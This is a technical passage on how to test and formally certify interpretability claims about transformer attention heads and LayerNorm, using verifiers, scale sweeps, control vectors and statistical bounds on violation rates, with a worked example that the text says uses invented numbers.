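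Even the altered model does not depend entirely on the verified circuit. Before installing the programs, Somani disabled both heads in the model without normalisation, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Another route through the network could therefore produce most of the correct choices without those heads, and that route remains in the final model. The proof shows that the circuit is sufficient on its own, but not that the full model relies on it.

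A result about an altered model can still transfer to the original if their outputs are close enough. If each logit differs by at most δ between the models on some input, the gap between any two logits differs by at most 2δ. So if one logit exceeds another by more than 2δ in the altered model, it is also larger in the original. For a gap of 0.3, this guarantee requires δ to be below 0.15. To transfer a certified radius, the bound on logit differences must hold at every shifted vector within that radius, not just at the recorded vector.

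One can check a finite list of prompts by running the original model on each. Doing this for the 1,280 prompts would show whether the model chooses the same quotation marks, but not whether it uses the same mechanism.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models share mechanisms. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for a task. They then check whether a variant's internal vectors are more similar to those of the model it was made from than to those of the other model. If the two models can't be distinguished by this similarity, the score is 1.

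On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. One could use the same test to compare a model before and after removing LayerNorm. A high score would be evidence that the two versions share a mechanism, but it would not establish that a proof about one holds for the other.

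### Test the substitution on a given model

The first step is to record the divisor at every normalisation, for every token in the inputs that the claim covers. If it ranges from a to b, the constant with the smallest worst-case relative error is s = (a + b)/2, and the error is

(b − a) / (b + a)

A range from 9 to 11 gives an error of 10%. If a single token raises the maximum to 300, the error is 94%, and the constant is useless for the other tokens.

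That token is often the first one, which can have its own constant if the proof allows it. With causal attention, the first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If every input starts with the same token, the first token's divisor at each normalisation is the same for every input, so a separate constant can match it exactly.

The next step is to substitute the constants without retraining, first at one normalisation at a time and then at all of them together. Single substitutions show which normalisations matter most, but their errors can add up, and a proof about a fully linearised network needs all the substitutions at once. Fine-tuning at this stage would produce a different model, so the comparison would no longer test the original one.

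Finally, compare the outputs on the inputs the claim covers, including the longest texts and any unusual characters. For a claim about predictions, record the largest logit difference δ and check that the smallest proved gap exceeds 2δ. For a claim about an attention head, also compare its attention scores, because the head can attend to a different token without changing the model's predictions. Average loss is a poor substitute for either comparison, as the three failures in 10,000 samples showed for GPT-2 XL.

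If a claim covers too many inputs to test, the largest difference between the original and modified models on a sample doesn't bound the difference on the other inputs. Proving the claim for the original model then requires either a bound on how much the normalisation divisor can vary across all the inputs or a verifier that keeps the normalisation.

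## Check certificates that keep normalisation and cover small regions

A verifier uses the network's trained weights to compute certificates for a bounded region of inputs, such as every vector within 0.001 of a recorded vector in each coordinate. No quantity has to go to infinity, so normalisation cannot make the theorem's conditions impossible to meet. But normalisation makes certificates harder to compute, and the region may be too small to contain a vector from any other text.

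### Carry a set of vectors through LayerNorm

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each number. LayerNorm maps the last coordinate of the earlier example vector, (1, 3, 3, 9), to 1.67. The table shows the range of this output when every input coordinate can move by up to r in either direction.

| r | True range | Interval arithmetic |
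|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 to 1.68 | 1.51 to 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 to 1.72 | 1.03 to 2.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 to 1.73 | 0.63 to 4.43 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 to 1.73 | 0 to 3,162 |

Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the divisor separately. At r = 0.5 it combines a numerator of 6 with a standard deviation of 2.24, although no vector in the region has both. At r = 2.5 the interval for every coordinate's difference from the mean includes zero. The lower bound on the variance is therefore zero, although the true standard deviation never falls below 1.06, and only ε keeps the result finite.

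These errors grow with each layer. Zhang and colleagues used this method in BERT-tiny, a two-layer model of width 128, and reported intervals about 10¹⁵ wide.

Verifiers can reduce the problem by tracking which values depend on each other. The documentation of LeanCert, which provides verified interval arithmetic for transformer components, gives an example in which a value x and the mean both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic bounds x minus the mean between −0.2 and 0.2, even when the two are always equal.

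A zonotope avoids this error by representing each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of shared factors between −1 and 1. If the example vector is (1 + α, 3 + α, 3 + α, 9 + α), subtracting the mean cancels α exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation is still nonlinear, so the verifier approximates it with a straight line and adds an error term. That term grows with the square of the region's size and shrinks with the cube of the standard deviation.

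### Earlier verifiers and their treatment of LayerNorm

The first transformer verifiers bounded each operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs. For a product qk, with both numbers between −1 and 1, one upper bound is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, this bound is 3, while the product is −1. Another upper bound, −q + k + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at q = −1 and k = 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two bounds and tunes the blend for each product. On six-layer models, this certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the older method's.

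However, the normalisation in their standard test models does not divide by the standard deviation, so the operation is linear and the hardest step disappears. The improvement therefore concerns attention and does not show how loose the bounds would become with full LayerNorm.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes instead of linear bounds and certified radii 28 times larger on average than earlier methods did.

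Another approach is to define the region after the normalisation. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) perturbs the normalised vectors that each head of GPT-2 small takes as input, then bounds the head's output in a chosen direction. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently when the query is fixed, but finding it is NP-hard when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, even with two tokens.

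For the hard case, Ataei gives an upper bound whose error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the error by four but only halves the range of the output. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used linear method, on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. A weak certificate can come from a loose verifier or a fragile head, and interpretability researchers can't tell which without a limit on the verifier's error.

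### Three questions about an attention head

Zhang and colleagues let the embeddings of all the tokens in a text change at once, each coordinate by up to r. They then try to prove three kinds of statement about a head at a given query position:

1. The token with the highest attention weight stays the same. A more general version covers the top k tokens.
2. A chosen set of tokens, called the evidence, keeps at least a stated share of the attention.
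3. The entropy of the attention weights stays within a computed range. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight and ln 8, or 2.08, when eight tokens share it equally.

None of these statements assumes hard attention. The second would nearly do so with a threshold of 0.99, but most of the experiments use 0.2, which for eight tokens is only 1.6 times an equal share of the attention.

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so answering the first question only requires the sign of each score difference. Suppose the query is a single number between 0.9 and 1.1, and two keys are 10 and 9.5. The scores range from 9 to 11 and from 8.55 to 10.45, so the intervals overlap. But the first score exceeds the second by 0.5 times the query, which is at least 0.45, so the first key always gets more attention.

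Zhang and colleagues preserve such cancellations by using constrained polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in shared factors. Sums and products of these polynomials are exact, so a query-key product adds no error.

The constraints are equations that every real vector satisfies, and one of them is that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the verifier has bounded three weights as follows:

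- first token: 0.45 to 0.7
- second token: 0.2 to 0.5
- third token: 0.2 to 0.4

Taken separately, these bounds allow the second token to have a higher weight than the first. But the first and third tokens have a combined weight of at least 0.65, so the second has at most 0.35. The first token therefore always has the highest weight.

### What the LayerNorm identity adds

The second constraint is the LayerNorm identity used earlier, which limits the size of each output coordinate to √(d − 1) before the gain and bias. The range of coordinate k after the gain is therefore at most

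2 |γₖ| √(d − 1)

however large the input region is and however many layers precede it. For BERT-tiny with gain 1, this caps the width at 22.5, compared with 10¹⁵ for plain intervals.

Zhang and colleagues tested each constraint separately on small two-layer transformers. The table shows the average width of the output bounds.

| Constraints | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 197 | 4,481 |
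| LayerNorm only | 1.10 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Softmax only | 0.70 | 32 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

At the smallest radius, the LayerNorm constraint makes no difference. At larger radii it prevents the explosion, but the bound widths then barely change with the radius, which suggests that they have reached the cap. The same seems to happen in a model of width 128, where the average bound width was 233 at a radius of 0.01 and 234 at 0.1. A bound at the cap only restates what the normalisation formula allows, so a useful certificate needs bounds well below it.

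### Two GPT-2 heads with the same published role

Earlier work classified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as duplicate-token heads. When a word appears for the second time, such a head attends to its first appearance. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that repeat a name and tried to certify that each head's top token at the second occurrence stays the same.

| Head | Expected pattern without perturbation | Certified at r = 0.0005 | At r = 0.001 | At r = 0.002 |
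|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Inspecting single inputs reveals part of the difference, because head 0.1 fails to show the expected pattern on 24 unperturbed sentences. They describe the difference as invisible to such inspection, which is only partly right. The certificates also show that the head's top token may be easy to change on nearly all of the other sentences.

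The verifier proved stability on one of the 60 sentences (1.7%). It did not prove that the other 59 are unstable, but most of them probably are. In a separate test of all twelve heads in this layer, at a radius of 0.001, the verifier certified 70.2% of cases. A search found counterexamples in 27.3%, so no correct verifier could have certified more than 72.7%.

The three questions can also have different answers for the same head. On 30 prompts whose last token repeats the first, head 0.5 kept enough weight on its evidence token in 90% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but the top token was certified in only 47%. Another token could overtake the evidence token even when the evidence token's share stayed at 0.2 or above.

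Stability also doesn't measure importance. In a two-head model with 1,218 parameters, trained on a task that requires finding a marked token, the more stable head did not track the token. Removing that head left an average accuracy under attack of 84.5% over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% when the head to remove was chosen by its gradient, a common method.

### Certified rates fall with depth and model size

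The next table gives the certified rate for the top token in several layers and the share of cases where the search found no counterexample.

| Model and layer | r | Certified | No counterexample found | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 1 |
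| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 3 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 3 |

Each text is eight tokens long, and every head and query position counts as a separate case. The growing gap between the last two percentages suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds, not from less stable heads. The alternatives did worse, with interval arithmetic certifying 26.9% and CROWN 0.2% in the second layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and GPT-2 medium has 24, so these results cover only the early layers of each model.

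Some of the rates are also hard to reconcile with GPT-2's causal attention. The first of the eight tokens can attend only to itself, so the token it attends to most can't change, and any method should certify at least one case in eight, or 12.5%. Yet at a radius of 0.005 in the first layer, the reported rates are 9.6% for the new method and 0.2% for CROWN. The calculations may have left out the causal mask, in which case the rates apply to heads that can also attend to later tokens.

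### Sampled error estimates and soundness

A verifier is sound if every statement it certifies is true. In the first layer, the top-token certificates rest on proved formulas alone. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

J is the matrix of derivatives at x. The exact error depends on how much the derivatives vary over the whole region. The researchers estimate this variation by measuring it at 30 sampled points, taking the largest value, and adding a margin that includes a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The derivatives may vary more at points they didn't sample, so a certificate that uses this estimate is not a proof.

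They argue that soundness is preserved because a proved error bound is always available and always larger than the estimate, but a proof that needs the bound does not go through with the estimate. On one four-layer model of width 8, the proved bound was 249 and the sampled estimate was 0.22. With gain 1, LayerNorm limits the range of a coordinate to 5.3 at that width, so the proved bound could not certify anything there.

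When the researchers certified GPT-2's next-token predictions with a safety factor of 1.5, an attack changed two of the certified predictions. They raised the factor to 2 and found no more such cases, but this lowered the share of predictions certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

They report no contradictions in 450 tests, but the tests come from 150 texts at three radii each, and 45 of the tests produced no certificate that could be contradicted. The GPT-2 tests include the cases used to choose the new factor, so they are not an independent check of it. All 450 tests concern the models' final predictions, not attention.

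Some of the attention results appear contradictory. In the last layer of the four-layer model, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified the top token in 85% of 40 cases, but the search found counterexamples in 20%. If both figures cover the same cases, at least two certificates are false.

The discrepancy is much larger for the evidence question in GPT-2's first layer. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% survived the search, so at least 40% were certified even though the search found a counterexample. This is evidence of an error unless the two procedures tested different conditions, although Zhang and colleagues present the higher certified rate as an advantage of their method. The entropy ranges have the same problem, because the certified range of 0.229 is narrower than the range of 0.269 that the search observed.

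The top-token results for GPT-2 don't show this conflict, and the comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer, uses only those results. They are the safest of the method's attention certificates. The certificates for deeper layers are better treated as strong tests until someone replaces the sampled estimate with a proved bound.

### Does the region contain any other text?

Zhang and colleagues compared their radii with the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny. For each of the 30,522 tokens, they found the distance to the nearest other token, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest of these distances was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. A box with a radius of 0.002 around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt's embeddings. The radius would have to be at least 15 times larger for the box to include another prompt.

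A certificate for such a box can hold for infinitely many vectors, only one of which comes from text. It shows that the head's behaviour does not depend on the exact values of that prompt's embeddings. It also covers people who can edit embeddings directly, as in prompt tuning, which trains input vectors that need not match any token. It can also cover rounding of the embeddings, since storing a coordinate of 0.1 in bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.00024. But if a user replaces "doctor" with "nurse", the new prompt is outside the box and needs its own certificate.

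Normalisation magnifies small differences between short vectors, so the same radius is a much harder test for short vectors than for long ones. At width 768, changing every coordinate by 0.001 can turn a vector of length 0.2 by 8 degrees, but a vector of length 60 by only 0.03 degrees.

To cover real variation in wording, Zhang and colleagues built regions from five paraphrases of equal length. If x̄ is the average of their embeddings and xᵢ is the i-th paraphrase, the region consists of

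x̄ + α₁(x₁ − x̄) + … + α₅(x₅ − x̄)

with every α between −1 and 1. These regions spread up to 3,500 times wider than the small box. They tested three sets of paraphrases on the two heads in BERT-tiny's first layer.

| | Small box, both heads | Paraphrases, first head | Paraphrases, second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token certified | Nearly all | 43–57% | 0–57% |
| Evidence certified | Nearly all | 71% | 14–71% |
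| Width of entropy range | Very small | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

The results for the small box did not distinguish the heads, while those for the larger regions suggest that the first head is more stable. But the evidence is weak. The percentages are all multiples of one seventh, as they would be with seven query positions per set, so a difference of 14 points may come from a single position.

The region also contains many vectors that do not represent paraphrases. For example, if one coordinate is 0 in four of the paraphrases and 1 in the fifth, the region includes values from −1.4 to 1.8 for that coordinate. Certification may therefore fail because of vectors far outside the range of the actual sentences.

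The region also leaves out most other paraphrases. Five points span at most four dimensions, while seven tokens of width 128 have 896 coordinates, so a sixth paraphrase with a new word will almost certainly lie outside the region. The certificate is sure to cover only the original five texts, which could be checked without a verifier by running the model on each one.

Regions are more useful when they cover too many texts to run one by one. If each of ten words has five possible forms, there are about 9.8 million combinations. Bonaert and colleagues certified sentiment predictions for long sequences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. A successful certificate covers every combination of the listed synonyms, as well as the vectors between them.

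For a single head, Ataei proves that the exact worst case over listed token substitutions can be computed efficiently, without including vectors that lie between those of the listed tokens. This works especially well in the first layer of GPT-2, where a normalised vector depends only on the token and its position. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible vectors, few enough to list. In later layers, each vector also depends on the earlier text, so a complete list is impractical.

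### Restrict the region to vectors that normalisation allows

When a region is defined after the normalisation, an ordinary ball or box includes vectors that the layer can never receive. Excluding them makes the certificate easier to prove, and it still covers all the same text inputs. How much easier depends on which direction matters for the certificate.

Suppose y is a normalised vector of width 768, so its length is 27.7, and the region is the ball of radius 1 around y. A neuron whose weight vector has length 1 takes y as input. The table shows how far the neuron's pre-activation can fall within the full ball, and within the part of the ball that lies on the sphere of radius 27.7.

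| Angle between the weights and y | Full ball | On the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.018 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.72 |
| 90° | 1 | 1.00 |

When the angle between a neuron's weights and y is 0 degrees, changes within the full ball lower the pre-activation by shortening y, which normalisation does not permit. At 90 degrees, turning y has as much effect as any other change, so excluding changes in length gains nothing. Most directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular to y, so the gain is small for them. It is largest for the neurons that respond most strongly to y, including those driven by a massive activation.

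Verifiers usually need regions with flat sides, which can't match a sphere exactly. But over a distance of 1, this sphere curves away from a flat surface by only 0.018, so a slab of that thickness contains every allowed vector and keeps most of the benefit.

Limiting the length of the whole vector, as well as each coordinate, is important for large regions. Capping every coordinate at 27.7 still allows a vector of length 767. A neuron whose weights have equal size and mixed signs could then reach a pre-activation of 767, compared with 27.7 on the sphere. An attention score between two such vectors could be about 767 times too large.

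Most of the remaining vectors may still be ones that no text produces. A quick check is to record the layer's input for many prompts other than the one the certificate was built around, and find the input nearest to the centre of the region. If that input is outside the region, the certificate covers none of these other prompts.

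## Test a proved property on recorded activations

Most of the finite conditions worked out so far involve a number one can record while the network runs, such as a margin or a divisor. This test compares the recorded numbers with the values a theorem requires.

### Write the claim so that it can fail

Since a softmax head never copies one token exactly, a testable claim names the token, the tolerance and the inputs:

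‖output − vᵢ‖ ≤ 0.01 D, at every closing bracket in source code of up to 1,000 tokens

The matching opening bracket is i, its value vector is vᵢ, and D is again the largest distance between vᵢ and any other value vector in the text. Dividing by D stops the tolerance from depending on the size of the value matrix. If i were defined as the highest-scoring token instead, a head that always copied the wrong bracket could pass.

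The tolerance depends on how the claim will be used. If the next layer only has to distinguish true from false, an error of 25% may be harmless, but a proof that chains many heads together requires a much smaller error. The tester should fix the tolerance before looking at the data. Otherwise the tester could choose the smallest tolerance at which the head passes, which would invalidate the statistics below.

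### Record the scale variable, including its extremes

The next step is to identify the quantity that the proof takes to a limit or holds constant.

| Claim | Scale variable | Values that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| A head copies one token | Margin | The smallest |
| GELU acts like ReLU | Size of the pre-activation | Those near zero |
| A constant can replace the normalisation's divisor | Divisor | The smallest and largest |
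| An error in one layer causes at most a proportional error in the output | Length of later activations | The shortest |

The last row comes from a theorem by Kashyap and colleagues. The theorem assumes that activation vectors in later layers almost never have a length below some positive number r. Recorded activations can test any proposed r, since a single shorter vector would cast doubt on it.

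Storing every vector is rarely practical. Gupta and colleagues report that their million tokens produced many terabytes of data. It takes less storage to calculate the scale variable during the run, keep a histogram of it, and save the full text of the few hundred most extreme cases so they can be run again.

The histograms should be separate for each layer, token position, input length and text source. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that residual stream vectors in the same layer have similar norms. In the later layers of eight models, the standard deviation of the norm was at most 14.6% of its mean. But the measurements cover only the last token of each text, so they can't support a claim about every position, including the first, where massive activations usually occur.

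### Multiply the scale

A scale sweep multiplies the relevant quantity by 1, 2, 4 and so on to find the multiple at which the property begins to hold. For an attention head, the sweep multiplies only the final scores, whereas Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, ran such a sweep on six small attention modules trained on the card game SET. The task was to determine whether any two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand. The modules were trained with 8 cards on the table and tested with 364.

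| Scores multiplied by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% |
| 2 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 98.7% |
| 8 | 99.7% |
| Zero-temperature limit | 99.8% |

The modules had learned to rank the right pair of cards first, but their scores were too small given the number of competing pairs. A theorem about the zero-temperature limit would describe the modules badly as they are, though it would describe them well if their scores were four times as large.

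Sharpening does not help when the ranking is wrong. Mohsenvand also trained softmax networks to pick the item with the highest priority from a set. The networks' learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. This error made no difference among 16 items, but among thousands the gap between the best two is often smaller than the error. A property that still fails at a multiple of 1,000 probably fails in the limit too. If it does, either the theorem's conclusion is wrong for this head or its assumptions don't hold.

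Other scale variables need a different sweep. For GELU, one can replace GELU(x) with GELU(cx)/c and increase c. For a divisor σ, one can replace σ with σ^(1−t) · s^t, where s is the proposed constant, and move t from 0 (the original network) to 1 (the linear version).

Once the sweep has found a threshold, the tester compares it with the histogram. If a head needs four times its usual scores, the tester should check whether any recorded queries, even 1%, already have margins that large. The comparison should use the head's own output, because later layers have never received the output of an artificially sharpened head and their response to it is hard to interpret.

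### Compare with vectors of the same length

A property may hold because of the particular vectors that text produces, or because the weights would produce it for almost any vector. To find out, one can replace the layer's input with a control vector of the same length and repeat the test. A milder version turns the original vector x towards a control direction:

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · u

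where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to x. The length stays the same at every angle α. This suits normalised layers, which respond only to direction apart from the effect of ε. For LayerNorm, the tester should subtract the means of x and u first.

| Control | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | Everything else |
| Shuffled coordinates | Length, mean and largest coordinate | Which coordinate has which value |
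| Mixture of real vectors, rescaled | Length and, roughly, the directions in which activations vary | The match with any one text |

Shuffling the coordinates of a normalised vector before applying the gain gives another vector that normalisation can produce. But shuffling moves a massive activation to a coordinate that normally never has one, so tokens with massive activations need separate results.

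Random directions are often too weak a control. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) changed activations in the middle of GPT-2 small over about two million tokens of text. Changes along random directions affected the predictions less than changes along directions with the same covariance as real activations. Changes along the difference between two unrelated real activations had about the same effect as the covariance-matched changes.

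This choice had already led to a misleading result. Earlier work found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions far more than a random change of the same size did, and called the errors pathological. Compared with the more realistic controls, the reconstruction errors were mostly unremarkable, although this varied by layer.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in controls that move from the original activation x towards another activation z. The direction z − x includes −x, so moving along it partly erases x. Rotating x towards z without changing the length of x avoids this, because only the part of z perpendicular to x affects the result.

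Comparing a change with random changes of the same length can show that its direction matters. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly until someone reworded them. For 72 such failures, they moved an internal vector halfway back towards its value for the original wording. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, compared with 2.78% for the random changes.

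The effect of a control isn't always close to zero. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random changes made some of the larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), random changes made a model's ratings worse in all 20 runs across different tasks. It is therefore more useful to compare the real direction with the control than with no change.

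Steering methods that preserve a vector's length can still differ in strength. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two such methods and finds that they behave differently because they turn individual tokens by different angles. A control should therefore match the angle as well as the length.

### Activations that no text produces

Trained networks respond differently to real activations and to artificial ones. In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early residual stream vectors of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. When they started from a real activation, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch they call an activation plateau. The predictions began to change at once when they started from a random vector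 with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A test on artificial vectors can therefore make a network look more sensitive to perturbations than it is on text.

Plateaus also make a network's final output a poor test of an internal property. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took two texts that differ only in the last token and gradually moved an early activation of GPT-2 Large from its value on the first text to its value on the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text most of the way, then switched abruptly. The plateaus were flatter when more layers separated the change from the measurement. A property could therefore fail substantially in an attention head without visibly changing the prediction.

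Normalisation is not necessary for plateaus. Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus as the original. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the feed-forward layers' outputs fixed, but not when they held the attention layers' outputs fixed. LayerNorm may still contribute in the original model, because the residual stream vectors get shorter near the point where the output switches, and LayerNorm magnifies changes to shorter vectors more.

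Regions of stable output are also much larger than the linear pieces that some theorems count. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), moving between two prompts typically crosses only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates change sign. So a steady output is not evidence that the activation has stayed inside one linear piece.

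Some directions leave the plateau sooner than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the angle at which the change in a late layer passes a threshold. They compared single directions, such as the difference between sentences with "he" and "she", with mixtures of two. If two directions are equally sensitive, their formula implies that an even mixture needs a change larger by a factor of

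2^(1/2 − 1/p)

where p is fitted to the data and equals 2 when mixtures are just as effective. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions with a known meaning and 2.02 for differences between randomly paired activations. An even mixture of two meaningful directions therefore needs a change about 5% larger. The effect is small but consistent across six models and several text sources. It suggests that mixtures are a reasonable control, but that they slightly underestimate the network's response to a single meaningful direction.

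### Search for violations

Random changes to an activation rarely produce the worst case. Suppose a head's keys are fixed, and its margin over one competitor is m · y, where m has length 1 and y is a normalised vector of width 768. Turning y by 8.3 degrees in the worst direction lowers a margin of 15 to 11.5, the margin required earlier for 1,000 tokens. The same turn in a random direction lowers the margin from 15 to only about 14.8.

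A gradient search for violations starts from a recorded normalised vector, takes a small step that lowers the margin, subtracts the mean if the layer uses LayerNorm, rescales the vector to length √d, and repeats. For most attention heads this will eventually find a violation, because the sphere contains points where attention scores tie, so the useful result is the angle between the recorded vector and the nearest violation found. If the search finds no violations, ruling them out still requires a certificate.

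A violation on the sphere may not correspond to any text, so the second search changes tokens instead, and any violation it finds is a real counterexample. It starts from the saved texts with the smallest margins, tries replacements for each token, and keeps those that lower the margin further.

Directed searches can find more failures than ordinary sampling. Hu and colleagues searched for rewordings of 241 new questions, using a score calculated from the model's internal vectors and without looking at its answers. The model failed on 20.02% of the rewordings the search selected and 2.49% of low-risk controls. It failed on 8.06% of an earlier set of rewordings that they had not selected for risk.

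### Bound the violation rate

Suppose the true violation rate is p. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 samples violates the property, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no violations. A bound of one in a million would require about 3 million samples without a violation.

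| Violations in 3,000 samples | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The samples have to be independent, and tokens from the same document are not. If 3,000 tokens come from 30 documents, and the tokens in each document either all violate the property or all satisfy it, there are only 30 independent samples and the bound is 9.5%.

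Failures in Hu and colleagues' data cluster in this way. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewordings (six for each of 399 questions). Independent failures would have affected about 158 questions, but these affected only 93. The researchers therefore resampled whole questions to calculate their error ranges. This bootstrap method doesn't work when there are no violations, because every resample also has none and the estimated range is exactly zero.

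Reusing the same controls causes the same problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report where in a text someone has injected a vector into their activations. With random vectors, Gemma's accuracy was 0% over 180,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on its accuracy would be 0.0017%. But the trials used only 600 random directions, 300 times each, so the data support only an upper bound of about 0.5% on the share of random directions that ever work.

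The simplest solution is to treat each document as one sample and count it as a violation if the property fails anywhere in it. If 3,000 sampled documents contain no violations, then at most 0.1% of documents from that source contain one, at 95% confidence. This is much stronger than the same bound for tokens. If 0.1% of tokens violated the property independently, 63% of documents with 1,000 tokens would contain at least one violation.

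Testing many heads loosens the bound for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so for all 144 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.05/144 chance of being wrong. This raises the bound for a clean sample of 3,000 from 0.1% to 0.27%.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the same source in the same way. If one prompt in a billion breaks the property, a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss it, but someone searching for that prompt may find it. The Kashyap theorem requires the minimum length to hold with probability 1, whereas 100 independent samples without a shorter vector would still allow a violation rate of 3%.

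### A worked example with invented numbers

The head, data and results in this example are invented. The tester checks whether the claim about closing brackets, with a tolerance of 1% of D, also holds at 16,000 tokens. The head has no query-key normalisation, and its temperature is 1.

The scale variable is the margin of the matching opening bracket over the best other token. By the earlier error bound, a margin of 11.5 guarantees that the error stays within the tolerance for 1,000 tokens, and 14.3 is enough for 16,000. The tester draws 3,000 code files for each length, cuts each off at a closing bracket so that the head attends over exactly that many tokens, and records one margin and one output error per file. The table shows three files for each length.

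| Tokens | File | Margin | Largest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Median margin | 15.2 | 0.025% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 30th-lowest margin | 12.6 | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | Lowest margin | 11.9 | 0.67% | 0.11% |
| 16,000 | Median margin | 14.6 | 0.72% | 0.03% |
| 16,000 | 30th-lowest margin | 8.9 | 69% | 2.1% |
| 16,000 | Lowest margin | −0.8 | 100% | 74% |

At 1,000 tokens, every margin is above 11.5, so the proof guarantees the tolerance for all 3,000 files. At 16,000 tokens, the median file meets the margin condition, but 1,290 files have margins below the required 14.3. Only 41 of those files exceed the tolerance. The margin condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound assumes that every other token scores as high as the best competitor.

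Scaling up the scores on the longer files shows why the 41 fail. Doubling the scores leaves 6 failures, and multiplying them by 4 leaves 3. Those 3 remain when the scores are multiplied by 8, because another token scores higher than the matching bracket. The other 38 failures come from a lack of sharpness.

For the controls, the tester returns to the shorter files and replaces the vector at the closing bracket with another of the same length. When the replacement has a random direction, the matching bracket ranks first in 3 of the 3,000 files, about what chance would give. When it is a mixture of vectors from other files, the matching bracket ranks first in 61. The property therefore depends on the vectors that closing brackets produce in real code, and it could fail on different text.

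Finally, the tester takes the 100 shorter files with the lowest margins and searches for token replacements that break the claim, changing at most five tokens in each. The search succeeds in 7 files.

At 1,000 tokens, the claim fails on at most 0.1% of files from this source, at 95% confidence, but it is not true of all code, since the search found counterexamples. At 16,000 tokens, it fails on 1.4% of the sampled files, with an upper bound of 1.8%. A proof that treats this head as an exact copy should therefore cover only files whose margins have been checked.

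### How the test goes wrong

Averages can hide complete failures. In Mohsenvand's sweep, the average accuracy of 72.0% at the original scores came from six modules, three of which performed at chance. If chance is 50%, the other three averaged 94%. Differences between directions can also vary from prompt to prompt. In one of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparisons, a meaningful direction had more effect than random ones on most prompts, but at some angles the share was as low as 63%.

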